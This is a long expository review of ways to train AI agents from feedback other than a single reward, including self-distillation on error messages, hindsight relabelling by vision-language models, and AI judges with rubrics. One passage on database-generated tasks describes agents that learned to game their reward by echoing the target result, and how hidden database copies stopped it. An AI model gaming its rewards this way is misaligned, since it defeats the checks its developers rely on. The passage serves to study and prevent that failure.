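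However, the critic had nearly 30 times as many parameters as the learner, and GRPO received no help from it. Some of the gain may have come from knowledge the larger model passed to the smaller one, which an interpreter's error message could not supply. Song and colleagues also point out that an agent able to run its code will often get error messages when people use it, while a human critique is usually available only during training. There is therefore more to gain from absorbing critiques into the model than from absorbing error messages.

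### Tasks that a database can generate

SDPO uses more of the feedback on each problem, but people still have to write the problems and their tests. In *EnvLunch*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) also generated the tasks automatically, using databases. A program chooses random operations that are valid for a database, such as filtering rows, joining two tables or counting groups, and runs them. The agent receives the database and the result and must find a query that produces the same result.

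One task pairs each baseball player's postseason batting records with the same player's fielding records, then counts the pairs for each number of fielding errors. Few people would ask for this, but to reconstruct it an agent has to inspect the tables, test guesses and correct its queries when they fail. It needs the same skills for useful questions.

An agent could cheat by printing the result it was given. The researchers prevent this by running its query on copies of the database that it never sees, with 30% of the rows deleted from all but the smallest tables. The reward depends on the copy where the agent's result agrees least with that of the hidden query. If the target is a count of 200 and the correct count in a copy is 140, a query that always prints 200 fails. Agents trained without these copies stopped consulting the database, and accuracy on new tasks of this kind fell from the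 untrained model's 28.1% to 16.8%. Agents trained with the copies scored 46.1%.

This training serves as a warm-up for ordinary reinforcement learning on annotated tasks. Liu and colleagues tested it on six data-analysis benchmarks with different numbers of annotated examples. On average, the warm-up raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points for a model with 9 billion parameters and by 9.6 points for one with 4 billion. In ten of the twelve comparisons, the model without a warm-up needed 8 to 32 times as many annotated examples to match the accuracy of the warmed-up model trained on the smallest set. In the other two, it never matched it. Average gains were smaller on seven other benchmarks, which included household tasks in a simulated home and the use of everyday apps.

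The reliability of the answers seems to matter. When the models wrote their own questions and answers about the same databases, the smaller model gained only 5.2 to 6.4 points. The larger model's results ranged from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 1.6, depending on how the questions were written. Those answers were unchecked, whereas the result of a hidden query is correct by construction.

EnvLunch trains with GRPO, so each attempt still receives only one number as its reward, but it reduces the need for people to specify tasks. A computer can generate the 1,600 warm-up tasks in 20 minutes.

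### When the message does not explain the mistake

Hübotter and colleagues warned that a model might learn nothing from uninformative feedback. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*. They allowed one attempt per problem in each round, so the model could not learn from other attempts at the same problem that had succeeded. In one set of tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model had to write programs in an unfamiliar language to check whether a tape of coloured symbols contained a given pattern. It solved 0.4% of the tasks before training and only 1.0% after SDPO.

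Zhang and colleagues argue that raw failure signals are often "diagnostic rather than instructional". They had the model write about why each attempt failed and keep a list of lessons from past attempts, then added both to the teacher's prompt. They also stored successful solutions for reuse. Accuracy rose to 35.8%.

One task shows what the reflections contributed. The model's first program failed because it referred to a state that didn't exist, and in its reflection the model turned this into a rule that every branch must lead to a declared state. The second program rejected any tape that began with a symbol outside the pattern. The third, meant to fix this, went into an infinite loop on empty tapes, and the fourth passed every test. After each failure, the model had to work out what the facts supplied by the environment implied for the next attempt.

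Feedback can also be redundant. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) trained a model with 120 billion parameters to write programs for graphics processors. SDPO with execution feedback reached 26.3% on average, while the same method without the feedback reached 30.4%. Results varied a lot between the three runs, but the version with feedback did worse in all of them. The paper suggests that a model of this size may already have the information that the messages contain. If that is right, the benefit of error messages need not keep growing with model size, though harder tasks might restore it.

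Agents that act over many turns face a further problem, since a tool's reply often doesn't reveal a mistake. The airline software in the earlier example confirmed the more expensive flight without reporting an error. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on the retail tasks of τ-bench and on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. With SDPO, which used tool outputs and no reward, the model scored 2.3 points lower than with GRPO on τ-bench and 7.1 points lower on AppWorld. When the model also learned to predict the environment's replies, it scored higher than with GRPO, by 4.1 points on τ-bench and 3.6 on AppWorld. Guo and colleagues conclude that putting the replies in the teacher's prompt uses only part of the information in them.

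### Wrong feedback and feedback that reveals too much

Self-distillation can tolerate some kinds of error. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a larger model's worked solutions to mathematics problems. Accuracy on text problems rose by 1.95 points whether the solutions ended in the right answer or a wrong one. On problems with images, accuracy rose by 3.7 points with correct solutions and 3.0 with incorrect ones. A model that imitated the solutions directly gained 2.1 points on the same image problems with correct solutions and 0.9 with incorrect ones.

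This seems to happen because a wrong solution usually contains a lot of sound reasoning. Radevski and colleagues found that correct and incorrect solutions pushed the student's tokens in almost the same direction, except near the final answer, which made up at most 2.3% of the tokens. But the larger model had solved each of these problems at least once, so its wrong solutions were probably close to correct. A faulty test is a different kind of error. If a test for the function above wrongly required n in the output, its message would concern the token that decides whether the program is correct, and training would presumably push that token the wrong way.

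Correct feedback can also harm a model if it reveals too much. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested SDPO on mathematics problems with full solutions in the teacher's prompt. One model's score on the AIME 2024 competition fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised the same model's score from 54.7% to 56.0%. The model used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 9 times per answer when it was given a solution, compared with 183 times without one. The student learned the same confidence but had no solution to rely on in the competition. Removing most of the reasoning from the solutions reduced the harm.

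Hübotter and colleagues counted shorter answers as an advantage. On chemistry questions, one model's answers were up to 11 times shorter than with GRPO and also more accurate. Kim, Luo and colleagues think the results differ because of the range of problems. A confident style works when the test questions closely resemble the training questions, but fails when the model has to recover from a wrong start on an unfamiliar problem.

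This criticism applies most directly to the sample solutions in SDPO's prompt. In their review of the field, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) rank error feedback among the safest things to show a teacher because it reveals little of the answer, though they acknowledge that the evidence for this ranking is incomplete. They also describe a loss of variety that average scores don't show. In one study of Qwen3-8B, self-distillation raised the success rate on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. Most of this research uses small Qwen models, whose scores can improve even with random rewards. Robert and Qader advise against using self-distillation in production without safeguards.

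### Error messages alongside rewards

Several groups now combine the two signals. Hübotter and colleagues found that a weighted average of the GRPO and SDPO advantages worked better than SDPO alone on their smallest model and slightly worse on larger ones. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) proposes using GRPO for correct attempts and SDPO for failed ones when the teacher has additional information. Zhang and colleagues' method became unstable late in training, and they suggest switching to GRPO once successes are common.

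Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with a reward for the whole attempt plus written hints at particular points. When the agent calls a tool that isn't available, the hint lists the tools that are. The model with the hint in its prompt acts as the teacher for that turn only, and this training makes the wrong tool less likely and a valid one more likely. Cursor also used hints to correct coding style and communication, for which software rarely produces an error message. It gives no separate figure for how much the hints helped.

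## The case for models that describe what the agent did

An error message describes what went wrong, but a failed attempt usually accomplishes something too. If a simulated household robot is told to "lift a plane" and lifts a banana instead, relabelling the attempt "lift a banana" turns it into a correct demonstration. Researchers have used this method, called hindsight experience replay, since 2017. A vision-language model, which has learned from images and text on the internet, can write the new instruction.

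### Finding an instruction that fits

Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, set out what a relabelling function has to do. Let f(g, s) equal 1 if the state s satisfies the goal g, and 0 otherwise. A relabelling function m takes a state and returns a goal that the state satisfies:

f(m(s), s) = 1 for every state s

If the goal is to move a robot's gripper to certain coordinates, labeling an attempt with the goal it achieved is trivial, since a program can read the final coordinates and declare them the goal. Labeling is harder when goals are expressed in language, because no formula turns the state of a room into a sentence and many sentences fit the same state. "Lift a banana", "lift something yellow" and "lift some food" are all valid labels for one attempt, but each teaches the agent a different word.

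Sumers and colleagues used a vision-language model as an approximate relabelling function. The model works from an image instead of the full state, so its descriptions can be wrong. The researchers chose the kind of description by changing the question they asked it.

### The simulator's labels as a yardstick

The researchers trained an agent to imitate recordings of people acting in a simulated house, leaving out every episode that mentioned any of ten test objects, such as a plane, a banana or a chair. The agent learned to pick things up but not the names of the ten objects. It then attempted the instruction "Lift an object" about 10,000 times in a room containing all ten.

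Flamingo, a vision-language model with 80 billion parameters, received the last image of each attempt and the question "What is this object?" A program turned each answer into an instruction, and the agent trained again by imitating its own attempts, now paired with the new instructions. For comparison, another agent trained on the same attempts with labels from the simulator instead.

| Labels used for retraining | Success at lifting the named object |
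|---|---|
| None (original agent) | 7.1% |
| Vision-language model | 64.4% |
| Simulator | 97.9% |

Only the labels differed between the two retrained agents, so the 33.5-point drop came from replacing the simulator with the model. The attempts themselves contained nearly everything the agent needed.

The researchers could also easily change what the model described by changing the question. In a room with five objects in random colours, they labelled the same set of attempts twice, first asking the model what the object was and then what colour it was. Agents trained on these labels succeeded 83.0% of the time with names and 80.6% with colours, compared with 97.6% and 99.5% for agents trained on the simulator's labels.

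Categories were harder to label. Asked whether an object was food or a toy, Flamingo often answered "toy" or "both" for food, because the simulated fruit looked like toy fruit. The agent trained on these answers succeeded 60.8% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Adding labelled example images to the prompt raised this to around 85%. The researchers also invented a user, John Doe, and gave the model examples of what he liked. The agent succeeded 76.7% of the time when he liked food and disliked toys, but only 64.2% when his tastes didn't follow those categories. A person still has to supply such preferences, and the model applied them less reliably when they didn't match a distinction it had already learned.

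The agent could already lift objects, so it learned from the labels what words meant, not how to move. The task also suited the method because one final image was enough to show what the agent had done.

### Why more accurate labels taught the agent less

Only 54.7% of Flamingo's labels in the first experiment named the right object. Sumers and colleagues raised the share of correct labels to 77.2% by putting 32 labelled examples in the prompt, but the retrained agent's success rate fell from 64.4% to 52.9%.

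The reason is the kind of mistake Flamingo made. Without examples, its incorrect labels usually contained none of the ten test words, such as when it called a racket a "ping pong paddle". With examples, it had learned which ten answers were expected, and when uncertain, it output one of them. Training on "lift a ping pong paddle" has little effect on an agent's test performance, but if "lift a car" is attached to an attempt that lifted a chair, the agent learns something false about a word it will need for the test.

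Accuracy and precision capture this difference. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, while precision is the share of correct labels among those that contain a test word. Suppose there are 100 attempts:

| | Correct | Wrong test word | No test word | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious labeller | 55 | 5 | 40 | 55% | 92% |
| Guessing labeller | 77 | 23 | 0 | 77% | 77% |

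The guessing labeller has higher accuracy, but the cautious one has higher precision, so when it gives an instruction such as "lift a car", that instruction is more likely to be correct. Across the ten objects and four sets of labels, Sumers and colleagues estimated that precision had nearly ten times the effect of accuracy on the agent's success.

The one benefit of the examples in the prompt was that Flamingo's confidence became a better guide to whether its labels were correct. When the researchers discarded the least confident half of the labels made with examples, the agent's success rose from 52.9% to 78.6%, the best result from any of the model's labels for this task. The same filter raised success only from 64.4% to 66.1% for labels made without examples.

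Which errors are harmless depends on what people will ask for. The test used ten nouns, so almost any other word was irrelevant. More words matter to an agent that must respond to open-ended requests, so some of the errors that were harmless here would presumably hurt it.

### More labels or cleaner labels

A team at Google faced the same choice with real robots. *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2022) used 80,000 demonstrations in which people steered a robot through tasks in an office kitchen. The operators had followed 551 standard commands, such as "pick apple", which left out much of what the recordings showed. The researchers paid people to look at the first and last frames of 2,800 of the demonstrations and describe them in their own words, collecting two descriptions of each.

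Their method, called DIAL, uses these descriptions to train a labeller for the rest. It starts with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence, and fine-tunes it on the human descriptions. CLIP then compares each demonstration with 18,719 candidate instructions, which come from the annotators and from the language model GPT-3, and gives each candidate a probability:

P(instruction | frames) = exp(d/α) / Σ exp(d′/α)

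Here d is the similarity between the instruction and the frames, the sum runs over all candidates, and α controls how strongly the probability favours the best match. The researchers could keep either a fixed number of top candidates for every demonstration or only those above a minimum probability. With a minimum of 20%, a demonstration can have anywhere from zero to five labels.

They tested the resulting policies on 60 instructions that appeared nowhere in the training data, such as "knock down the right soda". A policy trained on the standard commands and the human descriptions succeeded 42.5% of the time. Adding labels from CLIP had very different effects depending on the rule:

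| Labels kept | Number added | Accurate labels | Success on new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 10 per demonstration | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |
| Best 3 | 240,000 | 65.3% | 48.8% |
| Best 1 | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| Probability of at least 10% | 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| Probability of at least 20% | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| Probability of at least 30% | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |

With the loosest rules, the extra labels made the policy worse. The strictest rule also fell short of the best result, but only by three trials out of 80, which could easily be chance. The results support moderate filtering but don't establish which threshold is best.

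The improvement came from basing the labels on the recordings. When GPT-3 proposed alternative instructions without any visual information, success fell to 30.0%. The human descriptions also remained important after CLIP had learned from them. A policy trained on the standard commands and CLIP's labels, but not on the human descriptions themselves, succeeded only 36.7% of the time. DIAL therefore got more use out of a small amount of human annotation but still needed it.

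### Describing movement, and describing it cheaply

Because both CLIP and the annotators were given only the first and last frames, DIAL's labels could not describe how the robot carried out a task. Even models that process whole recordings have had difficulty describing this. *CAST* (2025), a study of robot navigation, found about 60% of its model's hindsight labels accurate. The model was good at recognising landmarks but often misjudged the robot's movement relative to them. One label described the robot moving along a path towards a building when it had left the path. Training on these labels still improved the policy.

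*Scaling Robot Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Labeling with Foundation Models* (2024) describes NILS, a system that divides the work among several models. NILS detects the objects in a video, tracks how they move and change, and looks for moments when one task ends and another begins. A language model then receives these observations as text, for instance that a drawer changed from open to closed, and writes the instruction. When NILS was given the correct boundaries between tasks, human evaluators accepted 84% of its labels, compared with 51% for GPT-4o and 16% for Gemini 1.5. They accepted 66% when NILS had to find the boundaries itself.

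Labelling 31,000 trajectories in this way cost about $200, while crowdworkers would have cost about $5,000. Human labels are an imperfect standard, since one crowdworker in this dataset entered a link to a YouTube video instead of a description. On two tasks with a real robot, a policy trained on NILS labels succeeded in 63% of attempts, compared with 60% for one trained on the crowdworkers' labels. The cheaper labels were therefore good enough for these tasks, but a difference of one attempt in 30 doesn't show that they were better.

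By 2026, developers were using models to label recordings on a scale that people could not match. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Xiaomi Robotics, 2026) used more than 100,000 hours of recordings of people doing tasks with handheld grippers. Software cut each recording into segments of equal length, and the model Qwen3.5-27B described how the grippers and objects changed in each one. Labelling the whole collection took roughly two weeks, whereas one person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 50 years just to watch it at normal speed.

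These captions describe changes in the scene, but people usually give robots commands, so the company trained the policy further on about 10,000 hours of data with instructions. For much of this data, people divided the clips by task and Qwen3.5 labelled them. For over 1,000 hours, human annotators provided both the boundaries and the instructions. Human annotation thus moved to this later stage, where the wording had to match what users would say.

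In a smaller experiment with 20,000 hours of captioned recordings, success on four household tasks in unfamiliar rooms rose from 26% without this pre-training to 75% with it. With an eighth of the recordings, success reached 53%. The gain reflects both the recorded movements and the captions, so it does not measure caption quality alone.

The most useful kind of description may also depend on the task. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) compares automatic descriptions of a robot's motion, the layout of the scene, the position of the robot's arm and the reasoning behind its actions. Choosing the best kind for each task worked better than using any one kind for every task.

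### What the theory assumes about the teacher

In the studies above, the labels arrived in a batch after the recordings were complete. *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire, 2024) analyses an agent that receives a description after every attempt. In round t, the agent gets an instruction xₜ and a context sₜ, such as the layout of a house, and produces a response yₜ, such as a route through it. A teacher then provides an instruction that suits this response. The agent never receives a reward or a correct response.

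The analysis assumes that the teacher draws each description from a fixed distribution P(x | y, s), which depends on the response and the context but not on what the agent had been asked to do. Each response has a hidden value, which is the probability that the teacher would describe it with the original instruction. Regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible responses over T rounds:

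Reg(T) = Σₜ [ max over y of P(xₜ | y, sₜ) − P(xₜ | yₜ, sₜ) ]

If the teacher would describe the best route as "go to the kitchen" 60% of the time, and the agent's route that way 10% of the time, the round adds 0.5.

Misra and colleagues prove that descriptions alone are not enough. If there are K possible responses, then for any learning method there is a situation in which regret after T rounds has a fixed chance of being at least √(KT)/8. The number of rounds needed to keep average regret low can therefore grow in proportion to K. A route of 20 steps with four choices at each step gives about a trillion possibilities, and in the worst case a description of one route gives no information about the others.

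Learning becomes feasible if similar responses get similar descriptions. Formally, P(x | y, s) = f(x) · g(y, s), where f and g each produce a list of d numbers and d is small. The setup assumes that the agent already has g, the representation of responses, and must learn f, the representation of instructions. In practice, g could come from a pretrained network. The LORIL algorithm estimates f from past descriptions and encourages exploration by giving a bonus to responses that differ from those already tried.

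Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, LORIL's regret is at most

√(T · d · log|F|)

where |F| is the number of candidate functions for f. The number of possible routes no longer appears. Total regret grows with √T, so average regret per round shrinks with 1/√T, and four times as many rounds roughly halve it. In small experiments, LORIL's regret was 12.3% lower than the next best method's on an artificial task and 4.8% lower on a task of choosing images, where the assumption about f and g did not hold.

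This guarantee covers variation in the teacher's wording but not systematic mistakes, because the teacher's descriptions define success. If a model consistently calls simulated fruit a toy, an agent that brings fruit when asked for a toy has low regret by this measure, even though the person who asked would consider the task failed.

### Relabelling failures during reinforcement learning

Relabelling can also help an agent that learns from reward but rarely receives any. With GRPO, a robot learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, and physical trials are expensive. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to recover a training signal from such groups.

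The model receives a video of one failed attempt and a list of the objects in the scene, and may answer that nothing meaningful happened. Otherwise it writes an instruction that the attempt fulfilled, such as "put the tape in the bowl" when the robot was supposed to put a green container there. It then scores every attempt in the group against this new instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if the outcome is unclear. All attempts get the same instruction because GRPO compares them with each other. Removing any of these safeguards, including the options to answer "nothing" or "unsure", reduced the method's benefit.

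The robot chose its actions under the old instruction, but training treats them as if it had chosen them under the new one. An exact correction would take the ratio of each action's probability under the new instruction to its probability under the old one, and multiply these ratios across all steps so far. Over a long attempt, this product shrinks to nearly zero. Its median was about 2 × 10⁻¹², which would have erased the training signal. Xu and colleagues instead use only the ratio for the current step, whose median was 0.94, and accept a small bias.

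In simulation, their method matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth as many attempts. On a physical robot arm, the success rate rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, while GRPO reached 22%. The new instructions did not have to resemble the original closely. A simulated robot that could not close a microwave succeeded 60% of the time after training on labels such as "pull the microwave door open", while GRPO alone stayed at zero. The researchers suggest that the robot reused what it had learned about the microwave and its door.

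The method also works for agents that act through text. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of an agent that compares seven suppliers and picks one just above the price limit. The agent failed its task, but its comparison was complete and would be correct under a higher limit. One language model writes a new request to match what the agent did, and a second, independently trained model has to agree that the attempt fulfils it. This check and a filter that removes attempts with serious reasoning errors reduced the share of bad labels from 5.9% to 2.9%. Relabelling 3,000 failures cost $2.98.

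Agents trained on both these examples and successful attempts did 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points better than agents trained on successes alone. Training on the same failures without new labels was far less effective. Ding's labels were much more accurate than those for robot videos, probably in part because a web agent's trajectory already records its actions and results as text. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) instead uses relabelling to build a written store of advice. The same behaviour produces a warning when it counts as a failure and a recommendation when it counts as a success at another task.

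An objection to relabelling is that it changes which tasks the agent practises. *Hindsight Planner* (2024) points out that relabelled examples reflect what the agent happened to do, which may differ from what people need. A clumsy robot that keeps pushing cups aside will collect many correct examples of doing so. Xu and colleagues limit this risk by continuing to train on the original instruction and relabelling only groups with low reward.

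### Lessons from an agent that is still learning

Relabelling changes the instruction but not the behaviour. If a description instead presents an agent's behaviour as the way to do the original task, the description's value depends on how good that agent was.

Blakeman and Mareschal (2022), in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, tested this with agents that had to cross a grid while avoiding penalty squares. Each agent had a neural network and a small memory for situations that the network evaluated poorly. After training, the agent made one more attempt, and the researchers recorded which memories it used and what it did each time. They kept only the memories that contributed more than half of the agent's estimate of a situation's value. They call the resulting short list of key situations, actions and values an explanation.

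New agents received this list before they started learning. When an agent came close to a listed situation, it could adopt the recorded action and value. With a list from the best agent after 1,000 episodes of training, new agents solved the grids in about 250 episodes.

The researchers also took lists from the same agent earlier in its training. New agents given these lists also learned quickly, but they usually ended up performing worse, because the lists steered them towards a solution that the earlier agent was still improving. In agents with the same kind of memory, the entries stayed fixed throughout training, so later experience could not overwrite them.

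## The case for models that judge what the agent did

A description records what an attempt achieved, but not whether the attempt was good. A program can check a database to see whether an agent booked the cheapest suitable flight, but it can't check whether a summary is clear or a reply is considerate, so developers of language models paid people to compare answers on those qualities. A judge model can make the same comparisons from a written instruction.

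### Written principles in place of human labels

This form of training goes back to Anthropic, where Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without human labels of harm. They wrote 16 principles instead. One was to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

In the first stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. When told to criticise this answer, it wrote that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy, and its revised answer advised against it. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. The researchers then trained a model to imitate the revisions.

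AI feedback came in the second stage. The new model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour. A separate language model then judged, in a multiple-choice format, which answer was better according to a randomly chosen principle. The probabilities it gave to "(A)" and "(B)" became the label for that pair.

Human annotators still made all 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, and people also wrote the principles, the worked examples in the judge's prompt and about a quarter of the provocative prompts. A single reward model was trained on both the human helpfulness comparisons and the harm labels, which came from a model.

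Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities. But the test favoured the AI labels in one respect, because the researchers told the crowdworkers to mark down evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", while the human labels came from an earlier project that had probably rewarded evasiveness. This mismatch also shows a practical advantage of the method, since developers who change their minds about what they want can rewrite a few sentences instead of collecting tens of thousands of new human labels.

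### How a judge's answer becomes a reward

Bai and colleagues changed both the starting model and the labels, so their results can't isolate the effect of the judge. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google compared RLAIF more directly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a paper first released in 2023.

For the task of summarising posts from the website Reddit, their judge received a definition of a good summary, a post, two candidate summaries and the words "Preferred Summary=". In the version that worked best, it first wrote out its reasoning. The researchers then recorded the log-probabilities, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, that it assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token, and converted them into a preference:

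P(first summary is better) = exp(ℓ₁) / (exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂))

The answer can depend on which summary comes first, which is called position bias. To counter it, the researchers asked about every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Order | ℓ₁ | ℓ₂ | Preference for summary A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, B second | −0.3 | −1.7 | 80% |
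| B first, A second | −0.6 | −1.0 | 40% |

The judge favoured whichever summary came first, but more strongly when that was A. Averaging its preferences across the two orders gives a soft label of 60% for A and 40% for B. If position alone had determined the answers, the preference for A would have been 80% when A came first and 20% when it came second, and the label would have been 50%, favouring neither summary.

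Position bias was much worse in smaller models. When each pair was shown in both orders, the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest version did so for 56% of pairs, nearly always the second.

A reward model then learns from the soft labels. For the pair above, its loss is

L = −0.6 log P − 0.4 log(1 − P)

where P is the Bradley–Terry probability that A is better. The loss is lowest when P is 60%, which corresponds to a score for A about 0.4 points above B's. Suppose the reward model currently puts A a full point ahead, which implies a P of 73%. The soft label narrows this gap, whereas a hard label of "A" would widen it. Bai and colleagues also found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones. When their judge reasoned first, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and they got the best results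 by limiting them to between 40% and 60%.

Lee and colleagues also tested a direct variant with no reward model. The judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the average of the ten ratings weighted by their probabilities. If the judge gives 20% to a rating of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is 7.1, which the researchers rescale to lie between −1 and 1. This is slower during training because the judge has to read every answer. But it avoids a problem with reward models, which learn from answers that the policy wrote before training and become less reliable as the policy changes.

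### The comparison with human feedback

Lee and colleagues trained the smallest PaLM 2 on summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels that the largest PaLM 2 gave to the same pairs of answers. Human raters then ranked the resulting policies' answers without knowing the source of the training labels. The baseline was the model before reinforcement learning.

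| Result | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful reply preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, raters chose the policy trained with AI feedback over the one trained with human feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Neither result differs significantly from an even split. The baseline's replies were harmless 64% of the time. Both kinds of training made summaries about a quarter longer, and adjusting for length removed more than half of their lead over the baseline but left the two kinds of feedback nearly equal.

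The judge agreed with human annotators on 78% of pairs of summaries. Earlier research had found that annotators agreed with each other on 73–77%. These figures aren't fully comparable, because Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs where the annotator was confident.

One estimate, using GPT-4's prices in 2023, put the cost of a label at $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. The gap has since grown. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* puts the cost in 2026 at less than $0.01 for a model's label and $1 or more for a person's, sometimes above $10.

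Surprisingly, labels from a judge no larger than the policy still improved the policy. This judge, the smallest PaLM 2, agreed with annotators on only 62.7% of pairs of summaries, yet raters preferred the policy trained on its labels to the baseline 68% of the time. Adjusted for length, the figure was 59%, the same as with the largest judge. Averaging over both orders of each pair and training on many labels may have removed much of the small judge's inconsistency.

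The small judge did better still with the direct variant, reaching 74% for summaries and 66% for helpful dialogue. In the dialogue experiment, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, so the improvement could not have come from a stronger model's knowledge. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for consistency, explains that such self-improvement depends on good behaviour being easier to verify than to generate.

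### What later comparisons found

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) later qualified these results in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They pointed out that many open models first learned to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then received feedback from the stronger GPT-4. With this recipe, feedback raised most models' scores by more than ten percentage points, but models that only imitated GPT-4's answers to the same prompts did as well or better. Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback had come from access to a stronger teacher.

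This does not explain the experiments in which Lee and colleagues used a judge as small as the policy. But it raises a question about their main experiment, because they never tested whether the small model could have learned just as much by imitating the large model's summaries. Sharma and colleagues compared AI feedback with imitation, not with human feedback. They also used the same model as the judge in training and the evaluator afterwards, so their scores measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

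Other researchers found that some human labels remain valuable. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human curation of the training comparisons improved a reward model by 2.3 points, more than any other step in the experiment, while adding uncurated comparisons made almost no difference. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model labels everything and people correct only the cases that are hard for the model. This system matched the accuracy of a fully human-annotated dataset with 6–7% of the human work. Lee and colleagues had seen no benefit from combining human and model labels, but they had not directed people to the difficult cases.

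### From single answers to trajectories and rubrics

A judge can compare a short summary with the original post, but an agent's trajectory may contain dozens of screens and still not include the evidence of success. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate software through its screens, reports that researchers use judges when a task is too ambiguous for fixed rules, and that judges reading a finished log often struggle with borderline cases.

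Some systems therefore let the judge gather evidence. In ProRe, a model breaks the question of success into smaller checks, and an agent carries them out in the live software. In the earlier example, where a booking request returned only "submitted", the checking agent could have opened the list of bookings. SmartSnap instead trains the agent being judged to collect screenshots that prove it finished the task, so the judge has less to read. ZeroGUI queries the judge repeatedly and accepts an attempt as successful only if every verdict is success.

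Other researchers make the question more specific by giving the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one task. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets. Lambert gives the example of a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some criteria are strict, such as including exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture. Others concern quality, such as whether the descriptions arouse curiosity. A model can write the rubric from the request, sometimes with the help of a reference answer, and give each criterion a weight.

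For the flight booking, a rubric might award 5 points for offering every suitable connection, 3 for asking what matters to the passenger and 2 for stating the price before booking. If the agent offered only the 6 p.m. connection but stated the price before booking, it would earn 2 points out of 10, whereas the database check gave the same attempt 0.

According to Lambert, training with rubrics has meaningfully improved models in areas such as scientific reasoning and factual accuracy. However, it moves some of the work from judging answers to writing criteria. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), in which a model grades its own answers against rubrics, found that rubrics tailored by experts made training significantly more effective.

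### An agent that judges its own steps

*StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses self-judgment to find bad steps in long tasks. The agent writes a short strategy before it starts and keeps it in view throughout. After the attempt, the same model reads the strategy and the list of actions, and flags every step that neither followed the strategy nor advanced the task, so useful departures from the plan are allowed. Each flagged step loses 0.1 from its reward, while the environment still determines whether the whole attempt succeeded.

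The researchers tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online store. They also tested a way to make the strategies more varied.

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies only | 79.0% | 64.0% |
| With self-judgment | 81.9% | 66.7% |
| With varied strategies | 87.9% | 64.6% |
| With both | 88.6% | 73.4% |

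On ALFWorld, the gains from self-judgment were within the variation between runs. On WebShop, self-judgment added almost nine points once the strategies were varied. It also adds little computation, since the model makes one judgment per attempt and an attempt may take dozens of steps.

Giving the judgments too much weight hurt performance. With a penalty of 1 instead of 0.1, success on WebShop fell to 61.8%, below the version with varied strategies and no judge. At that weight, a flagged step in a successful attempt can receive the same reward as a step in a failed one.

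But even a small penalty can have a large effect. Xue and colleagues use a version of GRPO that divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose every attempt in a group fails and the judge flags 10% of the steps. Leaving aside other penalties, the flagged steps get an advantage of −3 and the others get +0.33, whether the penalty is 1 or 0.01, so the judge alone determines what the agent learns. This may be why a penalty of 0.01 produced a success rate of 73.3% on WebShop, almost the same as a penalty of 0.1.

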